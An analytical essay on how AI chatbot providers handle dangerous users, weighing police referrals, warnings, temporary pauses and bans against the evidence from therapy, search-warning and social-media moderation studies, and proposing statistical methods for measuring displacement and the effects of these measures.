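The best-known evidence that reporting can backfire comes from psychotherapy. After a patient in California killed a student, Tatiana Tarasoff, the state's supreme court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. Many other states adopted similar duties. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared changes in homicide rates between states that introduced such laws at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. The proposed explanation is that dangerous patients avoided therapy or hid their thoughts, and that some therapists avoided dangerous patients.

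That result is hard to believe at face value. If people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, committed a tenth of all homicides, their killings would have had to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. Homicide also rose and fell for other reasons in those decades, including the crack cocaine trade, which hit states at different times. If it hit the states that adopted the duty harder, the study could have wrongly attributed killings unrelated to therapy to the law. The study gives good reason to look for a deterrent effect, but its estimate of the effect's size is unreliable.

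A patient who leaves therapy loses treatment, but a chatbot user who fears the police can switch to an open-weight model at home and keep talking without being reported. Referral could therefore displace even users whom no provider has banned. It could also deter people who are frightened by violent thoughts they would never act on from mentioning them to a chatbot, when they might have taken its advice to see a doctor.

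So far, many users don't seem to think about this. The Florida woman was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her "diary", and the Brazilian farmer tried to get round ChatGPT's refusals but went on confiding in it. But whenever an arrest makes the news, other users learn that someone may be reading. Careful planners will probably learn this first, so the users providers can still report will be the impulsive and the confused.

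### Counselling and exit programmes

Some people will accept help if nobody calls the police. In a randomised trial, Lätth and colleagues (2022) tested an anonymous online course of therapy called Prevent It on 160 people who viewed child sexual abuse material, most of whom they recruited through dark-web forums. Participants who received the therapy reduced their viewing time more than those given a placebo course, though the difference was small and based on self-reports.

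In November 2026, OpenAI announced measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). They don't depend on closing the account, and a provider could put the information about where to find help in a ban notice at almost no cost.

The evidence on extremism is much thinner. Exit programmes offer members of violent movements a mentor, therapy or help finding work. In a 2024 review for the Campbell Collaboration, which assesses social programmes, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues looked for studies of whether this kind of individual casework reduces radicalisation to violence, and found none rigorous enough to include. Programmes often publish low reoffending rates, but people who volunteer to leave a movement are the most likely to leave anyway. An AI company could reasonably refer users to these programmes, provided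 it didn't treat a referral as proof that the danger had passed.

### Police at the door

A mistaken referral can lead to an armed raid. In April 2026 RAID, a French police tactical unit, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing except ask a chatbot questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors hospitalised him against his will after his release from custody. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* reports that the FBI spotted the exchange, so OpenAI may not have made the referral. The man may have needed hospital care, but an armed raid is a dangerous way to get someone into hospital.

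Encounters with the police are most dangerous for people with mental illness, who are probably common among those who tell a chatbot they want to kill someone. The Treatment Advocacy Center, an American charity, estimated in 2015 that people with untreated severe mental illness were 16 times as likely as others to die in these encounters. The estimate is rough, but even a much smaller ratio would be a reason to send a mental health worker with the police, or instead of them, when the threat is vague.

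Civil libertarians object more broadly that the police normally need evidence, and often a judge's permission, before they can read someone's private papers. If a company reads everyone's conversations and passes on the alarming ones, the police receive the results of a search that no judge would have approved. Fernandes warns that anybody could be investigated simply because of how an AI system interpreted their words. A government could also pressure a company that already had the detectors and police contacts to help it find protesters, or women seeking illegal abortions.

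One reply is that people have always been free to report a threat they come across. A hotel cleaner who finds a rifle and a map of a school doesn't need a warrant to call the police. That justifies reporting what a company happens to find, but it is a weaker defence of searching a billion people's conversations for threats. A better reply is that providers already scan conversations for fraud, child abuse and hacking, so refusing to report threats would leave victims unwarned without making anyone's conversations private.

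The strongest safeguard against abuse is narrow grounds for referral. Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, told the BBC that a duty to act arises when there is a particular victim, the means to carry out the threat and an immediate risk. Her test would have covered the Florida stalker and probably the farmer. It might well have missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Users don't always reveal that much, which is why OpenAI loosened its own criteria.

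The law could also require providers to tell people afterwards that they had been reported, so that they could complain. Canada's privacy law already requires a company that discloses someone's information in an emergency to inform that person in writing without delay. For a suspected attacker, the provider would have to delay the notice until the police had reached him.

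## Warnings, limits and temporary pauses instead of a ban

Most users a provider flags haven't done enough to justify a call to the police, and many haven't done enough to justify a ban. When the video company invideo AI tried OpenAI's newest detector of child abuse images, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). When a ban isn't justified, a provider can warn users, give them less information or lock them out for a day.

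### Why a small obstacle might work

Warnings, limits and pauses can interrupt an impulse. Someone who asks a chatbot at 2 a.m. how to hurt his ex-wife may not want to know a few hours later, and a warning during the conversation gives him a chance to stop. Research on bridge barriers suggests that even a short delay can matter a great deal to a person in crisis.

A warning also shows the user that somebody has noticed. Criminologists' routine activity theory holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a target and the absence of a guardian who could prevent it. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues argue in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) that an online warning can stand in for the guardian. This should matter on chatbots because some users seem to think nobody is reading their conversations.

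A user who keeps his account also has less reason to go elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is worth 100 units to a teenager, 90 from schoolwork and small talk and 10 from long conversations about shootings. If he switched to a rival, he would lose 30 units through the effort of moving and the loss of his chat history. A ban takes away all 100, so he moves to a company that has never flagged him. If the provider only refuses to discuss shootings, he stays, because he loses 10 units instead of the 30 he would lose by switching.

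The result is different for someone who wants the chatbot mainly to plan violence. Limiting what it will tell him takes away nearly everything he wants from it, as a ban would, so he leaves. According to OpenAI, after ChatGPT began withholding the dangerous parts of its answers, the Tumbler Ridge shooter said she would switch models. A user who stays may still be talking about shootings on another chatbot while using this one for homework.

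### From a warning to a ban

The measures below run from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What the user gets | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message about the rules, the law or the harm | Carry on |
| Refusal with an offer of help | A helpline or website instead of an answer | Rephrase the request |
| Narrower answers | Less detail on dangerous subjects | Use the service for everything else |
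| Ended chat | A closed conversation | Start another |
| Pause | No access for a day or more | Wait, or open a new account |
| Ban | No access | Appeal, open a new account or leave |

A provider can skip or combine warnings, limits and temporary pauses. Each lets the user keep the account, so if the user stays, the provider will see what they do next.

OpenAI described its measures against violence on 30 October 2026, in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It will also be able to close a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or badly hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such closures. OpenAI still bans users it decides have broken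 its rules on violence.

In August 2025, Anthropic made a different choice when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. It instructed the models not to end a conversation if the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. Continuing a chat may keep feeding a violent idea, while ending it may cut a person off when a good answer could have calmed them down. Neither company seems to have published evidence on which happens more often.

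OpenAI announced a harsher sequence of measures on 16 November for people who try to get sexual material involving children. ChatGPT interrupts them with a warning that explains the consequences and points to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Newsroom America reports that repeated violations can lead to longer pauses, then to closure of the account or a report to the authorities. But if someone uploads actual abuse images, American law requires the provider to report them.

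OpenAI doesn't seem to have published results for either set of measures. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, so it can include only their first couple of months. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't promised to report how many chats ChatGPT ends. For now, the best evidence comes from warnings on other kinds of website.

### Warnings to people looking for abuse images

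Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues tested warnings with decoy websites. They built a working bodybuilding site and advertised it to young Australian men. On it they placed a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, which served as a lawful stand-in for abuse images. When men clicked the advertisement, software randomly sent some straight to the entrance of a fake pornography site and showed the others a warning first.

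According to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's database of crime prevention programmes, 73% of the 100 men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 48% of the 99 who were warned that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. In a second trial, the decoy offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Sixty percent of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who saw a written warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

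A third trial, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), also tested messages about confidential therapy. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) report in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that these messages deterred about as many men as the legal threats did.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the warnings caused the difference. But the trials measured only one click, so the researchers would not know if a man who turned back then found similar pornography on another site.

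*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) studied a much larger group. In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to British users whose searches suggested a sexual interest in children. In March 2022, it added a chatbot called reThink, which used scripted replies to direct people to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline.

Almost 82% of the 2.18 million sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Pornhub's data didn't cover the period before the warning, so nobody knows how many people would have searched only once without it. Some of the search terms were also ambiguous. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the 82% as a share of users, but a session here is the history attached to one browser cookie. Someone who browses in private mode can start a new session on every visit, and each session with only one suspect search would count towards the 82%.

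Pornhub also switched the chatbot off for four weeks in the summer of 2023. Suspect searches made up 0.080% of all searches in July 2022, with the chatbot on, and 0.088% in July 2023, with it off. However, Pornhub had rewritten the warning twice in the preceding weeks, which could also explain the difference. After the chatbot returned in August, the rate wasn't significantly different from the rate before Pornhub first used it. So the chatbot may have added a little to the warning's effect, or nothing.

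In the 37% of warned sessions that began with a suspect search, people didn't typically leave Pornhub after the warning. They made far fewer searches than other warned users but watched a similar number of videos on the site. This is consistent with the idea that friction gives people less reason to move elsewhere than a ban does, although Scanlan and colleagues couldn't tell whether they later visited other sites or the dark web.

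The chatbot appeared roughly 2.8 million times but led to only 490 visits to the helpline's website and about 68 calls or online chats.

Google had shown its own warning since 2013, mostly telling people how to report abuse images. In February 2025 it switched to a message about the consequences of looking for them, with links to confidential help. Umbach and colleagues compared about 700,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new message with 370,000 in five countries that never had a warning. With the new message, the share of sessions with a second suspect search was 3.8 percentage points lower than it would have been with the old one. The study doesn't show what effect the old warning had.

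The reduction persisted to the end of the data, 14 weeks after the change. The researchers could follow a person only within a single session of up to a day, so this shows that people kept responding to the message, but not whether any one person stayed away for 14 weeks. The researchers also acknowledge that a user who gave up looks the same in Google's records as one who closed the page and opened Tor to search the dark web.

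The dark-web search engine Ahmia blocks searches for abuse images and links to an anonymous self-help programme. Ó Ciardha and colleagues rewrote its warning page and tested nine messages over 70 days, choosing among them at random on seven of those days. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.7% to 15.7%. About half of the rise probably came from the new page's simpler layout, since a neutral message got 12.2% on the random days. Messages about harm to children led to clicks most often.

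But the new page produced no detectable fall in searches for abuse images. Such searches had already dropped by 58% between 2017 and 2024, which the researchers attribute to Ahmia's earlier blocking and warnings. Some of that drop could be displacement, as people learned that Ahmia would return nothing and switched to another search engine. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so its data can't distinguish people who stopped searching from those who searched elsewhere.

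Only 0.73% of Google's users clicked for help in a session, while Ahmia's users did so about 20 times as often. Anonymity may have made Ahmia's users less afraid, and its page offered little else to click on. A ChatGPT pause that leaves only specialist support available is more like Ahmia's page than Google's, which is a modest reason for optimism. But a click is a small step, and the online therapy trial described earlier found only a small reduction in viewing, even among people who enrolled.

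### Warnings and removals on social media

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues warned Twitter users that hate speech could get them suspended. They picked people who followed accounts that Twitter had just suspended and used hateful words in more than 3% of their tweets. According to Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*, about 3,700 people received a warning from an account run by the researchers, and 700 received none.

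The most politely worded warnings reduced hateful tweets by 15–20%, but the effect had faded a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). Strangers sent these warnings, and one from Twitter itself might have worked better. The researchers tracked only Twitter, so they would have missed anyone who moved to Gab and used the same language there.

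*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised trial in which Twitter asked some users to think again when they were about to post something offensive. In about two-thirds of cases, they posted the tweet unchanged. But users in the prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall, partly because they wrote fewer in the following weeks. This trial couldn't detect whether users moved to other platforms either, though few people would leave Twitter over a message they could dismiss with one tap.

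Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied a firmer measure, deleting comments, in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Facebook's software scores comments and deletes those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are almost the same, so comparing what the two groups of commenters do next gives a good estimate of the effect of deletion. Across 412 million comments, people whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less afterwards. Hiding comments had no clear effect.

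The drop in rule-breaking also lasted longer than the drop in commenting, so people seem to have kept using Facebook and behaved better. This is the best sign in these studies that friction can change people's conduct without driving them away. But the data covered only Facebook, and the same people could have been ruder on other sites.

### The people these trials missed

Most of these studies measured casual or impulsive behaviour. The men on the decoy site had come to read about bodybuilding, and many Twitter users write an insult in seconds. A man who has spent two months planning to kill his son has already had many chances to reconsider. In 5,637 sessions, the most persistent Pornhub users carried on no matter how many warnings they saw.

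Warnings let a provider see which users persist. If most people stop after one warning, someone who needs a fifth is more likely to be determined, so a reviewer should look at that account first. A provider that bans everyone at the first offence can't learn who would have stopped after a warning.

Warnings also become less effective over time. Requests for help through the reThink chatbot fell faster than the number of people seeing it, perhaps because the same people kept returning and had learned to ignore it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest changing the wording regularly. An AI chatbot could easily do this by writing a different message for each conversation.

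A warning can do harm when the user is a careful planner. He learns which request gave him away, and his account still works, so he can reword it until the warnings stop. A ban also reveals that the provider has noticed, but it at least makes him open a new account before he tries again. A warning may also prompt him to delete his files or act sooner, before anyone has contacted the police.

OpenAI's limits on details of past mass attacks apply whatever the user's age or purpose, so they also inconvenience historians, journalists and people who design school security. Constantin notes that users can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs. The limits cover details available elsewhere online, so both historians and attackers can still find them. The main benefit is probably that ChatGPT won't help someone compare massacres at length.

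Still, a mistaken warning does far less harm than a mistaken police visit, so a provider can warn, limit or pause a user on much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a referral was justified if the user had at least about a 1% chance of attacking. Suppose that ending a harmless person's chat does a thousandth of the harm of a mistaken referral, and that ending an attacker's chat is a tenth as likely as a referral to prevent the attack. The threshold then falls to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The imaginary detector that raised 1,000 false alarms for every attacker would easily meet that threshold without any human review. But this assumes that ending a chat never makes an attack more likely, which might be wrong for people who are planning one.

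### Where friction is a credible first step

The case for warnings and pauses is strongest for people who have just begun looking for sexual images of children. The trials dealt with behaviour close to theirs, some of these people stopped at least briefly, and confidential services exist to help them. OpenAI's approach of giving them a warning, a one-day pause and a way to contact specialists seems a better first response than an immediate ban, which could send a curious person to a fringe service. The same approach is a poor response to someone who trades images or has access to a child.

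Warnings, limits and temporary pauses are also reasonable for users, especially teenagers, who talk obsessively about violence without naming a victim or a date. Nobody has tested these measures on such users, but most of them will never attack anyone, and they probably use the chatbot for enough other things to want to keep their accounts.

With stalkers, limiting what the AI will write is more promising than issuing warnings. A limit such as Doe's proposed rule against diagnostic-style reports works even on a man who ignores every message about his behaviour, while a warning might only convince him that the company has taken his victim's side.

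Fraud crews and state influence teams will use warnings to learn what to reword, and they can keep working from a spare account during a pause. A limit that applies to every account could still slow them down.

A user who has named a victim and bought a gun shouldn't get a warning first. Before showing any sign that it has noticed him, the provider needs to decide whether to call the police.

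## How to measure whether bans and their alternatives reduce harm

If a provider bans twice as many people as it did last year, it may have improved its detection, lowered its threshold, gained customers or attracted more dangerous people. The number of bans alone doesn't show which. Counts of police requests are ambiguous too. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the next six months. Users may have become more dangerous, or more police officers may have learned how to submit requests.

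Bans, pauses and referrals are things a provider does. Measuring their effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without them.

An intervention can also work as intended without changing people's behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the second trial, a filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. People with the filter visited, read and wrote roughly as much as people without it, and they wrote a similar number of offensive posts. The filter spared them some unpleasant reading, but a company that counted only hidden posts wouldn't have known that their behaviour had barely changed.

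### The displacement quotient

Criminologists have a simple way to check whether a measure moved crime elsewhere. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in a target area with the change in the places crime would probably move to. For a ban, let *A* be misuse on the service that issued it, *B* misuse elsewhere, and *C* a comparison level of misuse that the ban shouldn't affect, perhaps in a country where the provider hasn't changed its rules. With 0 for the period before the ban and 1 for the period after:

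quotient = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

Suppose *A* falls from 100 incidents to 60, *B* rises from 50 to 65, and *C* stays at 100. *B*/*C* rises by 0.15 and *A*/*C* falls by 0.40, so the quotient is 0.15 / −0.40 = −0.375. The increase elsewhere offsets 37.5% of the reduction, so the ban prevents 25 incidents overall.

A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means that the ban backfired. A positive quotient means that misuse also fell elsewhere. These readings assume that the ban was followed by less misuse of the service that imposed it. If it wasn't, there was no gain to displace, and Bowers and Johnson would not attribute a rise elsewhere to the ban.

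The result depends heavily on *C*. If misuse in the comparison country had risen from 100 to 120, the same counts for *A* and *B* would give a quotient of −0.08, or almost no displacement. The provider would then conclude that most of the rise elsewhere would have happened anyway.

The quotient also depends on where researchers look for *B*. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) studied the rebuilding of public housing in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., using rings drawn 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. In Washington, crime seemed to fall in the surrounding area too, while the results in Milwaukee were mixed. An AI service has no surrounding streets where researchers can draw such rings, so they may miss incidents that move elsewhere. If another 15 incidents in the invented case took place on home computers, where nobody counted them,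 the true quotient would be −0.75.

Cahill warns that the quotient is only descriptive, and it gives no margin of error. In the invented case, total misuse fell by 25 incidents, but if incidents occur independently, chance alone would typically change a total that small by about 17. The quotient is even less reliable when *A* hardly changes. If *A* had fallen from 100 to 98, the quotient would have been −7.5.

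Displacement is also harder to detect than the initial fall in incidents. *Measuring immediate spatial displacement*, which draws on a policing experiment in Minneapolis, argues that studies designed to find a programme's main effect are usually poor at finding displacement. If the 15 extra incidents were spread over ten AI services, each would see only one or two more, too few for any of them to notice.

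Finally, the quotient counts incidents rather than harm. A stalker who sends a threat through another service counts the same as one who asks another chatbot for an address, so researchers would need to weight incidents by severity to estimate the net effect on harm.

### Comparing similar users

A better study would compare people who were equally worrying when the provider found them but were then treated differently, which often happens by accident.

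An AI provider could compare users just above and just below a threshold, as the Facebook study of deleted comments did. Suppose it scores flagged accounts from 0 to 100 and generally bans those at 80 or above. The comparison can work even if reviewers make exceptions. Suppose they ban 90% of users just above the threshold and 30% of those just below. Within a year, 9% of the users just above it and 12% of those just below threaten someone. The 3-point difference in threats comes from a 60-point difference in bans, so a ban reduces the chance of a threat by about 3 / 0.6 = 5 percentage points. This estimate applies to people whose ban depended on which side of the threshold they fell.

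In the Facebook study, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West found that among people with no recent violations, deletion led to about 0.12 fewer rule-breaking comments per person in the following week. People just below the threshold posted an average of 0.23. People who had recently broken the rules also lost the right to post for 24 hours. They posted about 0.28 fewer rule-breaking comments over four weeks, but the study can't separate the effects of the pause and the deletion.

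The main flaw in comparing users just above and just below a ban threshold is that it measures the effect of bans only on borderline cases. The most alarming users score 99, and everyone like them is banned, so there is no one to compare them with. Reviewers can also bias the comparison if they know the threshold and raise worrying users' scores above it.

If a provider assigns cases to reviewers at random, it can also compare what happens to users who get strict reviewers with what happens to those who get lenient ones. Strict reviewers might ban 60% of their cases and lenient ones 40%, so the provider wouldn't have to leave anyone unbanned for the sake of research. But strict reviewers may also call the police more often, which would make it hard to tell whether the bans or the police calls caused any difference.

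Delays in enforcement can also help measure its effects. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied a Reddit debating forum and used the delay before moderators removed a comment to separate the effect of the removal from the effect of whatever had provoked the comment. An AI provider could compare users whose cases waited one day for review with users whose cases waited a week. The comparison fails if reviewers take the most frightening cases first, as they should.

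A provider can also introduce a new rule in a few countries at a time, in random order, and use difference-in-differences to compare countries that have the rule with those still waiting for it. Of these comparisons, only this one would detect deterrence among people the provider never bans. It takes little extra work, since providers often introduce changes gradually anyway. Its main flaw is that something else may change at the same time, such as a rival releasing a new model or a shooting making the news. Nextdoor tested its first filter in five waves over two months and randomised users within each wave, which made the result much less likely to depend on one unusual week.

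### Randomising the milder measures

Providers can test warnings, limits and pauses in randomised trials, as Meta has shown. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.1 million Instagram accounts that software suspected of scraping, or automatically copying other users' data. Half got the existing rule, which paused accounts with high scores and left the rest alone. For the other half, a program chose among responses including a warning, a puzzle that is hard for software to solve, a code sent by text message, a pause and no action. Over two weeks, scraping was 59% lower in the second group, and those users were slightly more active on Instagram.

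That doesn't show that milder measures work better than closing accounts. The old rule was crude and let some flagged accounts carry on, and a similar trial on Facebook, which had better rules, found a reduction of only 4.5%. The trials also measured scraping only by the enrolled accounts, so someone who moved to another website would have appeared to stop.

Short trials can also mislead. When Meta added the warning to its options, scraping fell by 15%. A month later, the program used the warning in 4% of cases, down from 13%, because some scrapers had learned to get past it. A provider that tested a warning on fraud crews for two weeks could easily miss a similar adaptation.

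Researchers can study refusals without a trial, because a language model may refuse a request one day and answer a nearly identical one the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this inconsistency in old conversation logs from 15 models. In seven of the 13 comparisons that were precise enough to use, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, there was no clear effect.

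The method is cheap, at about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, but it measures only whether the user kept sending messages. A user who stops may have dropped the idea or opened a different chatbot, and one who continues may have accepted the refusal or may be rewording the request. In one of Kireyev's comparisons, refusals seemed to increase further messages, though not significantly, and he attributes this increase to users who kept trying.

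### Estimating returns that nobody noticed

A provider can count only the banned users it catches coming back, but it can estimate how many it misses using a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them and release them, then catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the general method and mentions that software engineers use it to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

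For banned users, the two catches could be two separate methods of detection. Suppose one compares devices and payment cards and finds 400 returning users, another compares writing and behaviour and finds 300, and 120 people appear on both lists. The estimated total is

400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

The two methods found 580 different people between them, so about 420 went unnoticed.

This calculation assumes that the methods are independent and that every returning user is equally likely to be caught, but neither is true. Someone careful enough to buy a new phone is probably careful about what he types, so both methods will tend to catch the same careless people. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The most careful users, who may also be the most dangerous, hardly affect the estimate.

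A provider could instead have specialists investigate a random sample of new accounts as thoroughly as possible, then check what share of the returning users they found the normal system had also caught. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) used a similar approach to estimate the number of hacked business accounts. If the normal system had caught 30% of the returning users in the sample and 300 returning users overall, the total would be about 1,000. But returning users are rare. If they make up one in 1,000 new accounts, the specialists would have to investigate 10,000 accounts to find about ten, intruding on thousands of innocent people.

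### Following people to other providers

Two providers could measure migration between their services without showing each other their lists of users. The first scrambles the phone number of every banned user with a secret key and sends the results to the second, which scrambles them again with its own key. They do the same in reverse with the second provider's new users. With a suitable scrambling method, the order of the keys doesn't matter, so a phone number on both lists ends up as the same string of characters. If the providers also shuffle the lists, they can count the matches without learning who matched.

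They would need a comparison group here too. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 banned users open an account with the second provider within a month, and so do 600 of 10,000 similar users who weren't banned. The ban caused about 900 people to move, or 9% of those banned. The second provider could also count how many of the matched accounts it later flagged, to get some idea of whether the people who moved were still dangerous.

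The main flaw is that people can use a different phone number. The companies would also have to refuse very short lists, because the match count for a one-name list would reveal where that person had gone.

A more serious problem is that none of the methods described so far can distinguish a banned user who has given up from one who now runs a model at home, because neither leaves a record with any provider. This makes bans look better than they are. It also makes monitoring look worse by comparison, because providers can record bad behaviour only by people who still use their services. A study that counted only what providers can see would probably favour bans even if they didn't reduce harm.

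Researchers can only partly get around this. A panel like the one in the Parler study could record the use of AI models on home computers. But would-be attackers are so rare that a panel of 100,000 people would probably not include any, and they are unlikely to join.

Police are better placed to find out what people use after a ban. When they arrest someone for planning an attack, they often seize his computer, which may contain a downloaded model and sometimes the conversations. A study of every such arrest in one country could show how many suspects had been banned from an AI service and what they used afterwards. It could also show whether switching to a model on their own computers is a common route to violence or mainly a theoretical one. It couldn't show how often bans work, because it wouldn't include anyone who gave up after a ban.

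### Why attacks can't be the only outcome

The most natural test of a ban on would-be attackers is whether fewer of them attack anyone. But attacks are so rare that even an enormous trial might not find out. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share who would attack without the ban, and *p*₂ is the share who would attack with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none.

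| Outcome without a ban | Outcome with a ban | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Half as many | About 470,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% fewer | About 15 million |
| 1 in 100 | Half as many | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 12 | Half as many | About 530 |

In the first row, a trial of a ban that prevents half of all attacks would need nearly a million flagged users, and the provider would have to wait for about 70 of them to attack someone. If the ban prevented one in ten attacks, which would still be well worth having, the trial would need about 30 million users.

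The last row needs a much smaller trial because it assumes that one in 12 people would attack someone, the share among those who remained after human review in the earlier invented example. But a provider couldn't leave half of such a dangerous group alone to see what happened, since about 44 of the people left alone would attack someone. A trial that counts attacks would therefore be either too large to run or too dangerous to allow.

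### Outcomes that happen more often

Researchers can measure events that are more common than serious harm and tend to come before it, as in the third row of the table. For would-be attackers, this might be a threat against a named person, an attempt to buy a weapon or a call to the police. A stalker's victim can report whether he has contacted her again. Banks and fraud victims can report how much money was lost, and researchers can count the real people who saw an influence campaign's posts.

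The data on these outcomes needs to cover both groups equally well. A ban ends misuse on the banned account, so the number of threats typed into it would fall to zero even if the person went on to make them by telephone. Police and court records don't have this problem, though they miss anything that nobody reports. In *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets*, Pihur (2022) tried to correct for underreporting on Snapchat by estimating how likely people are to report someone who mistreats them.

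A substitute measure can also improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Doctors used to give some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed sure to save lives, until a large trial in the 1980s found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. For dangerous users, the most tempting substitute measure is how much they use the chatbot, which would have been misleading in the Tumbler Ridge case if OpenAI's account is right.

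Measuring several outcomes is safer than measuring one. It is reasonable to believe that a ban made users less dangerous if they make fewer threats, have less contact with the police and worry the people around them less, but not if only their chatbot use falls.

### Who bears the risk of a trial

Much of the risk in a trial of bans falls on people who don't know about the trial, whereas patients in a medical trial have usually agreed to the risk they take. Doe, for example, probably wouldn't have agreed to a trial that decided at random whether her ex-boyfriend kept his account.

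The suspects couldn't properly consent either, because asking them would reveal that the provider had noticed them. Wilson and colleagues faced the same problem and relied on the terms of service that every Instagram user accepts, along with approval from Meta's reviewers. They argue that asking for consent would have changed how people behaved and who took part. This justification is probably good enough for a trial that makes suspected scrapers solve a puzzle, but it is weak for an experiment on people who may be violent or mentally ill.

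Malicious users could also take advantage of a trial that leaves some content unmoderated, as Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West point out. If fraudsters knew that a provider was leaving one in ten suspicious accounts open, they could open ten accounts and expect to keep about one.

Providers already treat dangerous users according to rules that nobody has tested. If a rule makes people more dangerous, applying it to everyone does more harm than applying it to half of them, and the provider never finds out because it has no comparison group. This is a good reason to run trials when reasonable reviewers disagree about what to do, but not to withhold a measure they believe would protect someone.

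Providers should randomise mainly in low-severity cases, and between options that all seem acceptable. They could compare a one-day pause with a one-week pause, or two versions of a warning. In more serious cases, they can give everyone the usual response and randomise who gets extra help. For instance, they could ban every user in the trial and send half of them a message from a counsellor. If the provider refers someone to the police, it could randomise whether a mental health service also gets in touch, where the law allows.

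Anyone who names a victim or mentions getting a weapon should leave the trial immediately and get the full response. The researchers should still count that person in their original group. Otherwise, a measure that drove more people to make threats would lose its worst cases and look safer than it was. An independent board that includes a representative for potential victims should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial.

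### An evaluation plan for each measure

The table describes a workable study of each measure. The monitoring study includes only cases where reviewers could reasonably choose either monitoring or a ban.

| Measure | Main outcome | Comparison group | Who holds the data | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Threats, fraud losses and arrests within a year, on or off the service | Users just below the ban threshold | The provider, other providers, banks and police | Mistaking a move to a home-run model for giving up |
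| Monitoring | The same, plus cases where new messages led to a timely intervention | Similar users whom other reviewers banned | The provider and police | Blaming monitoring for harm that a ban would only have hidden |
| Friction | Repeated dangerous requests within three months, and how many users leave | Flagged users who randomly get a different measure | The provider | Mistaking silence or careful rewording for a change of heart |
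| Referral | Violence, new threats and contact with support services within a year | Similar cases where reviewers disagreed or help came later | Police, courts and health services | Crediting the referral for attacks that would never have happened |

A provider could run only the friction study on its own. The others need records from police, courts, banks or competitors, and somebody would have to link those records to the right people without creating a public list of suspects. A university or statistics agency could do this more safely than an AI company.

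Every study should also count the harm to people the provider wrongly suspected. A ban policy that prevents ten threats but wrongly excludes 10,000 people may not be worth it, and an evaluation that measures only threats would not show this.

### What providers publish and what the law requires

The published figures fall far short of this. OpenAI reports how many requests for data it receives from governments and how many suspected cases of child abuse it reports to the American clearinghouse. As Bot Mutiny noted, OpenAI did not say how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had banned or paused when it announced its referral figure and its new limits on violent conversations in October. Anthropic publishes its total number of bans and successful appeals, which gives some indication of how often its bans are mistaken, but it does not publish what happened to the people it banned.

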